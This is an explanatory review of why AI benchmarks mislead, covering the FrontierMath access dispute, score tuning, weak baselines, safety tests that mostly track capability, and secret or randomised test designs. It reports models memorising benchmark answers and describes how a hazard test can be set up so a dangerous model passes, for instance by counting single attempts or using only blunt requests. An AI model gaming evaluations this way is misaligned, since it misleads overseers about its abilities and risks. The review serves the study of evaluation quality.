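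Dave and colleagues use the simulation to generate hypotheses, not to forecast. They chose the weights and the customers' needs themselves, and those choices affect the results. When they started the market with a different set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never grew in runs where simple rules replaced the language models. The simulation does show that companies can end up with misleading scores by investing wherever scores rise, without being told to game a test.

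### What a higher score is worth

All these models assume that high scores bring in money, but there is little direct evidence for this. Reiter, in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, writes that leaderboard positions are "worth real money (especially from investors)" but gives no figures. Branford and Kraft list downloads, citations and public trust as further rewards, but don't measure them either.

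Companies act as if scores matter. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, its marketing material showed a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath next to a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Customers could not yet use o3, so they had little else to judge it by. But a launch chart only shows what a company expects will impress people, and that expectation could be wrong.

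The buyers Hardy and colleagues interviewed used scores more to reject models than to choose them. If that is typical, a company needs a score close to its rivals' but gains little from another point or two. Dave and colleagues drew on the same few interviews to decide how customers in their simulation would respond to leaderboards.

A better model should both score higher and sell more, so a correlation between scores and sales would not show that high scores increase sales. Better evidence would come from cases in which public information about a score changed but the product did not. Llama 4 Maverick may be one such case. A researcher could check whether downloads fell after Chatbot Arena ranked the downloadable version far below the one Meta had advertised.

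### The FrontierMath agreement

FrontierMath shows how closely a developer can be involved in a benchmark whose results it advertises. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, built the benchmark, and its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains who paid for it. After a pilot that Nat Friedman funded, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owns them and had access to them and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising in January 2025. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

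The public learned this in stages. Epoch's contract barred it from revealing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The fifth, dated 20 December, acknowledged the company's "support in creating the benchmark" but did not explain its access to the problems. That access became public in January, after the post appeared.

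More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not even to discuss the problems by email, so many of them assumed that no AI company would see their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in reply to the post that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who the funder was or what access it had, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later said the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it had told only some of them.

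Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not trained on FrontierMath or on any data aimed at it. He said it had downloaded the problems long after freezing o3's training data, and had looked at the results only after choosing which version of o3 to announce. If that is right, OpenAI's access cannot have inflated the 25.2%. The critics gave reasons for doubt but no evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

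Nobody outside OpenAI could check the score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed it was legitimate but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen. Besiroglu's reply had given the impression that such a set already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would own and see the 50 new problems too, even if it did not get the solutions. A company that has the questions can work out the answers itself or practise on similar questions.

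Access can also help a developer that keeps its promise not to train on the problems. A contributor to the project argues in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* that machine learning research largely consists of trying many things and seeing what works, so a good test speeds it up. OpenAI could run FrontierMath whenever it liked and keep the training methods that raised the score, which is how adaptive overfitting begins. Its rivals had to rely on Epoch to test their models. OpenAI said it had not used the benchmark this way for o3, but Epoch's description of the agreement includes no ban on doing so later.

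Branford and Kraft write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That seems too strong, because a sponsor's access does not make a score false and Epoch remained free to publish its own tests, which it soon did. Its results for the smaller o3-mini differed from OpenAI's. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch as saying that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different set of problems. Epoch added that it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods.

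Since then, disclosure has changed more than access. Epoch promised to tell the public and all future contributors, from the start, about sponsors and their access. It also accepted another commission from OpenAI for harder problems. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a $70,000 grant in March 2025 from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving to improve FrontierMath. In June 2026, Epoch released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and still has exclusive access to part of it.

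### When a low score is good news

A company that wants to impress customers prefers tests that make its model look capable, but it may prefer tests that make the model look weak when they measure dangerous abilities. Dave and colleagues note that leading developers have tied release decisions to capability thresholds, which they check with internal tests. If a model stays below the threshold for hacking ability, for example, the company can release it without the extra safeguards or delay that a higher score would require. A high score on an easy safety test can have the same effect.

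A company can get a favourable result without falsifying anything. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a certain kind of cyberattack, and each attempt is independent. A test that allows one attempt gives a success rate of 20%. An attacker who can try ten times succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. If a model must score below 50% to pass, this one passes when the test allows one attempt and fails when it allows ten. A company could count single attempts in its hazard tests while advertising the best of several attempts on a programming benchmark, and every published number would be accurate. A safety test can also be too easy. If it contains only blunt requests for dangerous instructions, a model that refuses them all can pass, even if it answers the same requests when users disguise them as fiction.

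Laufer and colleagues discuss a comparable problem in universities. Students like high grades, and a university that inflates them may get better teaching evaluations and larger donations from alumni. Neither has much reason to complain, so the theoretical model also has to include society, whose interests the grades are supposed to serve. A company that designs, runs and marks its own hazard test is both the student and the university, while other people bear much of the risk if the grade is wrong.

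The incentive is well documented, both in companies' published thresholds and in the EU's AI Act. The claim that a company has chosen a weak hazard test to get a model released is an inference from that incentive, and neither Dave and colleagues nor Laufer and colleagues document such a case. Companies also have reasons to avoid weak tests, since a serious accident could drive away customers and bring lawsuits, although those losses are uncertain and would come later than the revenue from a release. An outsider who sees a low hazard score cannot easily tell whether the company chose a convenient test, made an honest mistake, or built a harmless model.

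### Evidence of restraint

If companies tuned heavily for the benchmarks they advertise, their models should look stronger on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with a method that places models and benchmarks on one scale. They fit the equation

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

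Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left 9 optimized-for benchmarks and 10 others. They estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group, using one benchmark at a time as a common reference point. On average, the estimates were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference is roughly two and a half months of progress.

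To test whether chance could explain the difference, Ho and colleagues randomly split the benchmarks into two groups 100 times for each reference benchmark. The p-value, the share of random splits with a difference at least as large, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the difference was not statistically significant.

With only 19 benchmarks, however, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. If the random gaps are roughly normally distributed, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that a gap had to reach about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant. The test would detect a true advantage of that size only about half the time.

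The method would also mostly miss inflation that was equal across companies, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores, and the inflated test would look easier. This is what happens in the two-company game, where both companies tune and neither gets ahead. Tuning for an advertised benchmark may also raise scores on similar ones that nobody advertises, which would narrow the gap between the groups. Google DeepMind, which competes on these benchmarks, funded the study and employs two of its authors. Still, the comparison could have revealed heavy tuning by some companies and not others, and Ho and colleagues found at most a small effect.

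Companies also need accurate tests for their own work. A developer that picks the wrong training method because of a misleading score can waste an expensive training run, and Besiroglu has said that AI companies benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests. This is a good reason to trust the tests that companies use internally to choose between methods. It is a weaker reason to trust the scores they publish, since a company can advertise with a different test from the one it uses to make decisions.

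OpenAI's conduct with public programming benchmarks is therefore more informative. Reiter suspected OpenAI of choosing corrections for SWE-bench Verified that favoured its own models, although he agreed that the changes made sense and fixed real problems. OpenAI later withdrew its support for that benchmark, even though its models scored well on it, and published evidence that one of them had memorised answers. Its withdrawal from SWE-Bench Pro is weaker evidence of restraint because, although the audit found real faults, GPT-5.5 had trailed Claude Opus 4.7 on that benchmark.

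## Why researchers and benchmark makers produce weak tests

Most academic researchers need publications rather than sales, and in much of machine learning, getting published requires beating the previous best score. The researcher who proposes a new method usually also picks the tests, runs the rival methods and decides which results go into the paper. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter says that no commercial software developer he has worked with would write code to get around a failing test, because the tests help them deliver a product that works. He argues that academics want the score itself and get little credit from their colleagues for careful experiments.

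### Weak baselines

A *baseline* is the existing method that a new one has to beat. A paper with sound tasks and a sound metric can still mislead readers if it compares the new method with a poor version of the old one. The best-measured case is in physics, where researchers train neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than ordinary numerical programs. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every paper up to April 2023 that made such a speed comparison. They found 82, and 76 of those claimed that machine learning was faster.

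They set two conditions for a fair comparison. The two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the ordinary program must be an efficient one for that equation. The first condition matters because a numerical program can trade accuracy for speed. Suppose a program divides a square into an $n \times n$ grid and needs a number of time steps proportional to $n$, so that its running time grows as $n^3$. On an 8 × 8 grid it runs $8^3 = 512$ times as fast as on a 64 × 64 grid. Someone who ignored the loss of accuracy could report a 512-fold speedup when only the grid had changed.

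Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one of the conditions, 14 met both and 2 were doubtful. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the neural network did worse than the baseline in seven. One of those seven networks was reported to be 12 times faster than the original baseline, but it was 35 to 500 times slower than a stronger one. In one of the other three comparisons, the network's advantage shrank from about 1,000 times to 7 times. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, so they don't give a failure rate for the whole field.

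Researchers also seldom reported bad results. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 papers with 60 others that used physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than ordinary programs at this job. Of the 76 abstracts, 61 mentioned speed relative to ordinary programs, compared with only 5 of the other 60, and just 7 of those 60 papers mentioned it anywhere. Part of the gap may be because researchers saw little point in repeating what everyone in their field knows. Still, someone who learned about the field from abstracts would read almost entirely about successes. In a random sample, 232 abstracts described good or bad experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good ones and none mentioned only bad ones.

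McGreivy and Hakim attribute weak tests to good intentions as well as career incentives. Many machine-learning researchers don't know which numerical method is fastest for a given equation, and they are looking for problems where their tools might help, so they take less interest in those where the tools don't. Every paper also involves dozens of choices, such as which equation to solve and which number to put in the abstract. Each choice may be defensible, but if researchers make them after seeing the results, most will favour the new method. Tuning can have the same effect, since a researcher who tries many settings of the new method but only one of its rival gives the new method more chances to score well by luck.

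### Cheap checks that researchers skip

Baselines may be less of a problem for language models, because the rival model is often one that anyone can run. But researchers show the same neglect when they report their scores. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) sampled 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 31 (16%) reported whether differences were statistically significant and 26 (13%) gave error bars or something similar. A quarter of the language papers tested for significance, but none of the 73 papers from the main vision conference did.

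More recent practice may be somewhat better. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) audits 27 papers from one narrow and very new area, and 15 of them (56%) gave confidence intervals or significance tests for their headline results, compared with at most 29% in the older sample. The samples are too different to establish a trend, though. The newer audit also found that at least seven teams had changed a design, metric or threshold after evaluating their model. One team redesigned its model's input several times, and the correlation between the model's video quality estimates and the reference values rose from 0.576 to 0.797. Some of that gain may be real, but measuring how much would require a fresh test.

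Many papers lack error bars, probably because calculating them rarely helps the researchers who do it. Suppose a new method leads by one point on 500 items. A paper can report this as a new record if it leaves out the error bar. Including one would show that the result may well be a tie, and the paper would have to compete for a conference place against others whose authors didn't check. Difficulty doesn't explain the omission. *evalci* (2026) presents a small program that calculates error bars from the item-by-item results that evaluation software already saves. It installs in under five minutes, and every statistical routine in it is decades old.

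### What benchmark makers gain

Benchmark makers get credit when they release a benchmark and others adopt it, but much less for maintaining it. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 critical studies published from 2014 to 2024 and describe a research culture that values work on models far more than work on data. One study they cite calls this an "incentive mismatch" between evaluating well and publishing new models. Hutchinson and colleagues found few papers whose only contribution was a new dataset for an existing task, and suspect that conference reviewers prefer more novel work. If so, a researcher who spends a year correcting the answers in someone else's benchmark will have little to publish.

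A benchmark doesn't need to be good to be adopted. According to Eriksson and colleagues, many benchmarks first appear alongside a new model and spread because other researchers cite the model. Once a benchmark is standard, reviewers expect scores on it, even if a more specialised test would suit the work better. A study of 3,765 benchmarks found that only a small minority became widely used. Another study compared clinical benchmarks with the tasks that medical staff most wanted help with, and found no benchmark for the most urgent tasks.

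Checks on benchmarks are inconsistent. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four came with the scripts needed to reproduce their results, and no more than ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance. Comparable figures for maintenance are harder to find, but in one case an outside team at Alibaba reviewed all of Humanity's Last Exam and corrected it.

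The review by Eriksson and colleagues is better evidence of why benchmarks go wrong than of how often they do. They started from one well-known critique, followed citations to and from it, and generally left out papers that introduce or apply a benchmark. So their sample is unlikely to include satisfied users of benchmarks.

### The price of a good question

Old exam questions and finished code repairs cost little to collect, and a program can grade the answers. Tasks that experts write from scratch can be very expensive. In AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Heiner gives a hypothetical estimate in which an engineer who costs $500,000 a year spends 60 hours on each task. At $250 an hour, each task costs $15,000, and 1,000 tasks cost $15 million. Replacing a third of the tasks every year, as models improve and the old ones become too easy, would cost another $5 million annually.

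Most benchmarks don't need tasks of that kind, but the estimate shows why their makers look for savings. Each saving has a drawback. Cutting Heiner's benchmark from 1,000 tasks to 100 would reduce its cost to $1.5 million, but the standard error for a model that solves half of them would rise from 1.6 percentage points to 5. Tasks taken from public material may already be in the models' training data, and cheaper workers may lack the expertise needed. AI models can write tasks, but a test of progress beyond today's models needs knowledge that those models don't have.

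Some benchmark makers are more hopeful about that last option. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, members of its benchmarking team discuss how AI can speed up building benchmarks and why saturation is less alarming than it seems. Heiner mainly objects to letting models supply the expertise. Models could still write the software for a test while people supply the ideas.

### Benchmarks as a public good

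Anyone can use a published benchmark without paying, and one team's use doesn't get in the way of another's. Economists call such things public goods and expect markets to supply too little of them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, apply this argument to the work of making a benchmark valid. Let $V(x)$ be the value to everyone of spending $x$ on expert questions, checks and replacements. Spending is worthwhile for society as long as another dollar produces at least a dollar of value, so it should stop where $V'(x) = 1$. A producer who keeps only a share $a$ of the value stops earlier, where

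$$a\,V'(x) = 1.$$

Suppose that spending $x$ on a benchmark makes it worth $V(x) = 2\sqrt{x}$ to society, with both amounts in millions of dollars. Then $V'(x) = 1/\sqrt{x}$, and the best level of spending is $x = 1$. A producer who keeps a share $a$ of the value spends until $a/\sqrt{x} = 1$, which gives $x = a^2$. A producer who keeps a quarter of the value therefore spends $62,500, and the benchmark is worth $500,000 to society instead of $2 million. A different curve would give different figures, but the producer spends too little whenever each additional dollar brings less benefit than the one before.

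The shortfall matters more because benchmarks become less useful as models improve. An item helps to rank the leading models only if some pass it and others fail, so its difficulty has to be close to the limit of what they can do. If a benchmark loses a third of its useful items every year, the rate at which Heiner would replace tasks, only about 30% are left after three years. The replacements have to be harder than the originals, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty. The producer pays these rising costs and still keeps only part of the benefit.

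Their evidence that costs rise is indirect. It comes from pay records for more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who did AI training and evaluation work through the company micro1. These workers earned more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This suggests that people who can do the hardest work are scarce. It doesn't show how the cost of a benchmark question rises with difficulty, because the records cover training and evaluation tasks in general.

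Esposito and Zhang also have ties to micro1, which recruits experts for this kind of work. Esposito is its chief economist, and both men co-wrote *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) with its founder, Ali Ansari. *No Last Mile* argues that demand for human evaluation work will persist even as models improve. The company would benefit if governments spent more on expert-written tests, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends. The public-goods argument is standard economics and doesn't depend on who makes it, but the claim that the experts are so scarce needs independent evidence.

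Nobody has measured $a$, which Esposito and Zhang list as a question for future research. Their model also leaves out some of a benchmark maker's rewards, such as citations and a say in what counts as progress. These help explain why researchers keep releasing thousands of benchmarks even though they capture so little of the value. The model therefore explains how much care goes into each benchmark more convincingly than it explains how many are made. Charging for access would let producers keep more of the value, but the most likely customers are the companies whose models take the test, and that can cause trouble, as it did with the FrontierMath agreement.

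### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

In safety research, a weak test can make ordinary progress in capability look like progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability. They gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order), with safety scores set up so that higher always meant safer.

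| Safety benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
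| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of only 0.68 with one another, so the first three benchmarks are hard to distinguish from capability tests. On the last three, more capable models tended to do worse. The choice of metric could matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Ren and colleagues used two common measures of *calibration*, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, on MMLU. One had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy and the other 0.20.

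A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability, since a model that repeats fewer myths is a better model. The score is misleading when someone offers it as proof that safety work succeeded, because a larger model would probably have scored higher without that work. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind and other developers have done this with the BBQ questions whose text makes the answer clear. Scores on those questions mostly follow capability (a correlation of 0.77), and BBQ's makers included them only for comparison with the ambiguous ones.

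Later work has found further problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of these, R-Judge, shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether the behaviour was unsafe. The official score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. The official score also rewards crying wolf. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that calls every record unsafe scores

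$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so this program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models with valid results scored lower, although all five had some ability to tell safe and unsafe records apart.

AgentHarm, another of the four, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest of 18 models, but it recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge and had the second-lowest score on GPQA, a difficult science test. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a model may look safe partly because it is too weak to do the harm.

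Wang and colleagues also describe a result of their own that disappeared when they tested more models. With seven models, scores on AgentHarm and one R-Judge measure had a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A team that stopped at seven models could have published a trade-off between two kinds of safety that was mostly due to chance.

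*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 test only for known risks in predetermined ways, such as with a fixed list of prompts, and 166 rely mainly on a pass rate. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 72 state which risks they leave out. Fixed prompts with pass-or-fail grades are cheap, but they can hide large differences in risk. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful requests (95.1%), but people make hateful requests more often. Allowing for that, the paper estimates about 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hateful ones in every 100,000 queries.

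*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes, however, that safety and capability are only partly correlated. Training aimed specifically at safe behaviour made agents substantially less vulnerable than general improvement alone would predict, so safety researchers have something separate to measure.

### Does later work correct the mistakes?

Cheap public tests have the advantage that people with little money can use them. Five researchers who all describe themselves as independent ran official tests on models from nine developers for the study of agent-safety benchmarks, and published what was wrong with the tests. They could not have done that with a $15 million benchmark that its owner kept private. The advantage is smaller for people who want to build models, because they still have to pay for training. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that industry's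 share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

Defenders of benchmarks can also argue that weak results do little lasting damage, because other researchers try a new method on their own problems and drop it if it fails. The image classifiers whose rankings held up on new pictures support this view. Researchers also sometimes discover that a model has relied on a shortcut. Eriksson and colleagues describe a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. *Beyond the Leaderboard* treats recent corrections to well-known agent benchmarks as a sign that the field is maturing.

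Citations did not favour fair comparisons among the fluid-flow papers, where nine of the ten most cited comparisons had weak baselines. Other researchers may have cited these papers for their methods and not for their claims about speed, and the most cited method still beat a strong baseline, though by less. But papers of this kind had been appearing since 2016, and the systematic check did not come until 2024. It took two physicists who knew the older numerical methods well enough to see what was wrong and were willing to read 82 papers and redo ten experiments. Few researchers have both the knowledge and a reason to do this work.

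Competition on benchmarks may also eliminate good ideas. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues compare research to evolution, in which a trait that arose for one purpose sometimes becomes vital for another. If a single kind of test decides what gets published, an idea that scores badly at first can be abandoned before anyone finds a use for it. They worry most about research into making AI safe and understandable, which may depend on discoveries nobody can specify in advance, and they propose several parallel systems of evaluation. Eriksson and colleagues cite a related argument that benchmarks hastened the decline of other approaches, such as Bayesian networks, after deep learning took off around 2014. Both arguments are plausible but hard to test, because deep learning also worked better on many practical problems and nobody can count the discoveries researchers would have made under a different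 system.

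## Hidden, changing and randomised tests

Developers can tailor a model to a test only if they have some idea of what the test will contain, so benchmark makers have tried keeping the items secret, replacing them regularly, generating them by program, and drawing a few at random from a larger pool. Each approach blocks some ways of inflating a score but not others.

### Secret items

Private benchmarks differ in who can see the items. ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles, has 120 "semi-private" and 120 fully private tasks, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The FrontierMath access rules below are as Epoch AI described them in January 2025.

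| Items | Who can see them | How systems take the test |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, public tasks | Anyone | On any computer |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks | ARC Prize and the companies whose servers receive them | Through those servers, under an agreement not to keep the data |
| ARC-AGI-2, private tasks | A few trusted people | Offline, in a contest |
| FrontierMath, most problems | Epoch AI and OpenAI, with solutions | Epoch AI or OpenAI runs the test |
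| FrontierMath, 50 held-out problems | Epoch AI; OpenAI sees the questions but not the solutions | Epoch AI runs the test |

Many leading models run only on their makers' servers, so evaluators have to send their questions to the company whose model they are testing. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with a school exam, where students forget most of what they read. A company can store every question it receives and may later train on it.

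ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep its hidden tasks, but it still calls the set semi-private because some tasks may leak over time. Strict secrecy can leave a leading model without a score. When Anthropic required users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts for 30 days, ARC Prize declined to run its hidden tasks on the model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

The fully private tasks avoid this risk because contestants hand over their programs, which then run without internet access. That rules out GPT, Gemini and Claude. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry built on an open model with 176 billion parameters. To fit the model on four graphics chips, its developers removed parts of it and stored many of the remaining numbers with three bits each. The entry scored 87.22% on the standings visible during the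 contest. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry scored 91.25% on the private tasks, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Leaked private tasks are unlikely to explain such a jump, but the result is weak evidence of how well the strongest closed models would do.

Keeping a test secret doesn't stop developers from training models on similar public puzzles. ARC tasks represent colours as numbers, and *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's own analysis, reports that models used the right colours without being told which number stood for which colour. The models had probably been trained on ARC material.

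ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can overfit to the public tasks more easily, so ARC Prize treats a shrinking gap between the scores as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks are leaking. But the gap also shrinks when a model nears 100% on both. ARC Prize verifies an outsider's ARC-AGI-2 entry only if the two scores are within 3 points of each other. At 85% accuracy, the standard error on 120 tasks is about 3.3 points, so some honest entries will fail this check by chance.

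Repeated scoring also reveals information about secret items. In 2025, ARC Prize received 15,154 contest entries from 1,455 teams. Teams saw their scores on the semi-private tasks during the contest, but ARC Prize awarded prizes based on the private ones, and teams had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores. ARC Prize's first benchmark had less protection because it had used the same 100 private tasks since 2019.

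### Renewed and generated items

New questions protect against memorisation even if the old ones have leaked. Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of the ten recent ones. LiveBench, a general test of language models, updates its tasks every month from recent sources. LiveCodeBench uses publication dates for the same purpose. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, and its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists 2026 as the last contest to use ARC-AGI-2.

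Changing the questions every month makes scores from different months hard to compare. Suppose one model scores 60% on March's questions and a newer one scores 57% on April's. The newer model may be worse, or April's questions may be harder. An evaluator can find out by giving April's questions to the older model. If it scores 52%, April's set is about 8 points harder, and the newer model is ahead by 5. But these extra runs cost money every month, and the older model may no longer be available.

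Regularly changing a test's questions also does little to prevent models from gaining an advantage by training on similar ones. Chatbot Arena gets new prompts every day, yet Cohere found that models trained on more of the Arena's past data won more often in new contests.

A program can produce new test items more cheaply than people can. One contest on the website AIcrowd uses small neural networks with random starting values as its test cases. According to *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the organisers will decide the prizes on networks generated from private *seeds*, the numbers that start a random generator. Contestants can't memorise these networks because nobody has generated them yet. The organisers will generate enough of them to reliably separate entries with similar scores.

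This approach works less well for questions in ordinary language. A template that changes the names and numbers in a word problem can produce thousands of items that all require the same method, and a developer who works out the template can generate unlimited practice material. Small changes can also spoil a question by altering the task, which is one reason Kelly and colleagues had to discard so many groups from their benchmark of questions that most people find easy.

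Language models can write more varied tests, but with mixed results. *BenchBench* (2026) checked whether such tests ranked models in the same order as a reference ranking. In some settings they consistently did, but in others the order depended more on which model had written the test. The study also found that models did better on tests written by a model from their own family, though these effects were mostly small.

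### Why a random draw can reward untested abilities

Even a benchmark with no leaks may cover only some of the abilities that matter. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in a paper that shares its main title, *Strategic Evaluation*, with the earlier work by Laufer and colleagues. They describe a game between an evaluator, who acts in society's interest, and a developer, who wants a high score. The evaluator first announces a scoring rule and a method of choosing tasks. The developer then builds a model $\theta$, and the evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score. What society gets from the model is

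$$u(\theta) = \sum_{f \in F} \mu(f)\, f(\theta),$$

where $F$ is the set of all tasks, $f(\theta)$ is the model's performance on task $f$, and $\mu(f)$ is the task's importance. A task can be a single question or a whole dataset. Neither side knows every task, and the developer may know of some that the evaluator has never considered.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer's score gains nothing from abilities those tasks don't test. Suppose society cares equally about mathematics and French, but the evaluator has only mathematics tests. The developer puts a share $x$ of its effort into mathematics and the rest into French, and its performance in the two subjects is $\sqrt{x}$ and $\sqrt{1-x}$ respectively. It therefore chooses $x = 1$, which gives an average of 0.5 over the two subjects, compared with 0.71 for an even split.

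Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list secret and announces only that it will draw one task at random. A developer that expects mathematics with probability $p$ will maximise $p\sqrt{x} + (1-p)\sqrt{1-x}$, which gives

$$x = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}.$$

If the developer thinks the two subjects are equally likely to be tested, it splits its effort evenly and society gets 0.71, even though the evaluator has no French test. The random draw works here because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test.

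Truong and colleagues prove that, compared with having the best possible model, society loses at most $4B$ times the distance between the developer's beliefs about what will be tested and the tasks' true importance. $B$ is the largest difference in performance between any two models on any one task. The distance is the *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any group of tasks. If the developer expects the evaluator to test exactly what society needs, this distance is zero and the developer builds the best model for society.

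The worst-case result about fixed tests shows that, for any published list, there could be other tasks on which the developer's best choice serves society badly. The list would do less harm if work on mathematics, say, also improved a model's French. This often seems to happen, since the equally prepared models that Zhang and colleagues compared differed mostly in general ability.

Randomness can also help when everyone knows the tasks but not their weights. Truong, Wang and colleagues describe an economic model in which the person setting a reward announces that they will choose between two sets of weights at random. This can work better than any fully open scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more about their own strengths than the person setting the reward does.

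### What repeated draws reveal

The developer learns from each draw. In the example, suppose it starts by considering the two subjects equally likely and then sees three mathematics tasks in a row. A standard updating rule raises $p$ from 1/2 to 4/5. The developer now puts 94% of its effort into mathematics, and society's average falls from 0.71 to 0.61. After eight mathematics tasks, $p$ is 9/10 and the average is 0.55.

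Drawing fewer tasks slows this learning but makes the score less precise. If the evaluator draws $k$ tasks per round and task scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the variance of the average is about $s^2/k$, as long as $k$ is small compared with the pool. After $t$ rounds, the loss to society is at most

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt + |F|},$$

where $|F|$ is the number of tasks that exist. With 1,000 tasks, four rounds and a standard deviation of 20 points, the trade-off looks like this:

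| Tasks per round | Tasks revealed | Standard error of the score | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 6.3 points | $0.15B$ |
| 100 | 400 | 2.0 points | $1.14B$ |

The loss can never exceed $B$, so the limit for 100 tasks guarantees nothing. If there are 1,000 tasks in total, the formula gives no useful limit once the developer has seen about 333 of them, which happens in the fourth round with 100 tasks per round and in the 34th with 10.

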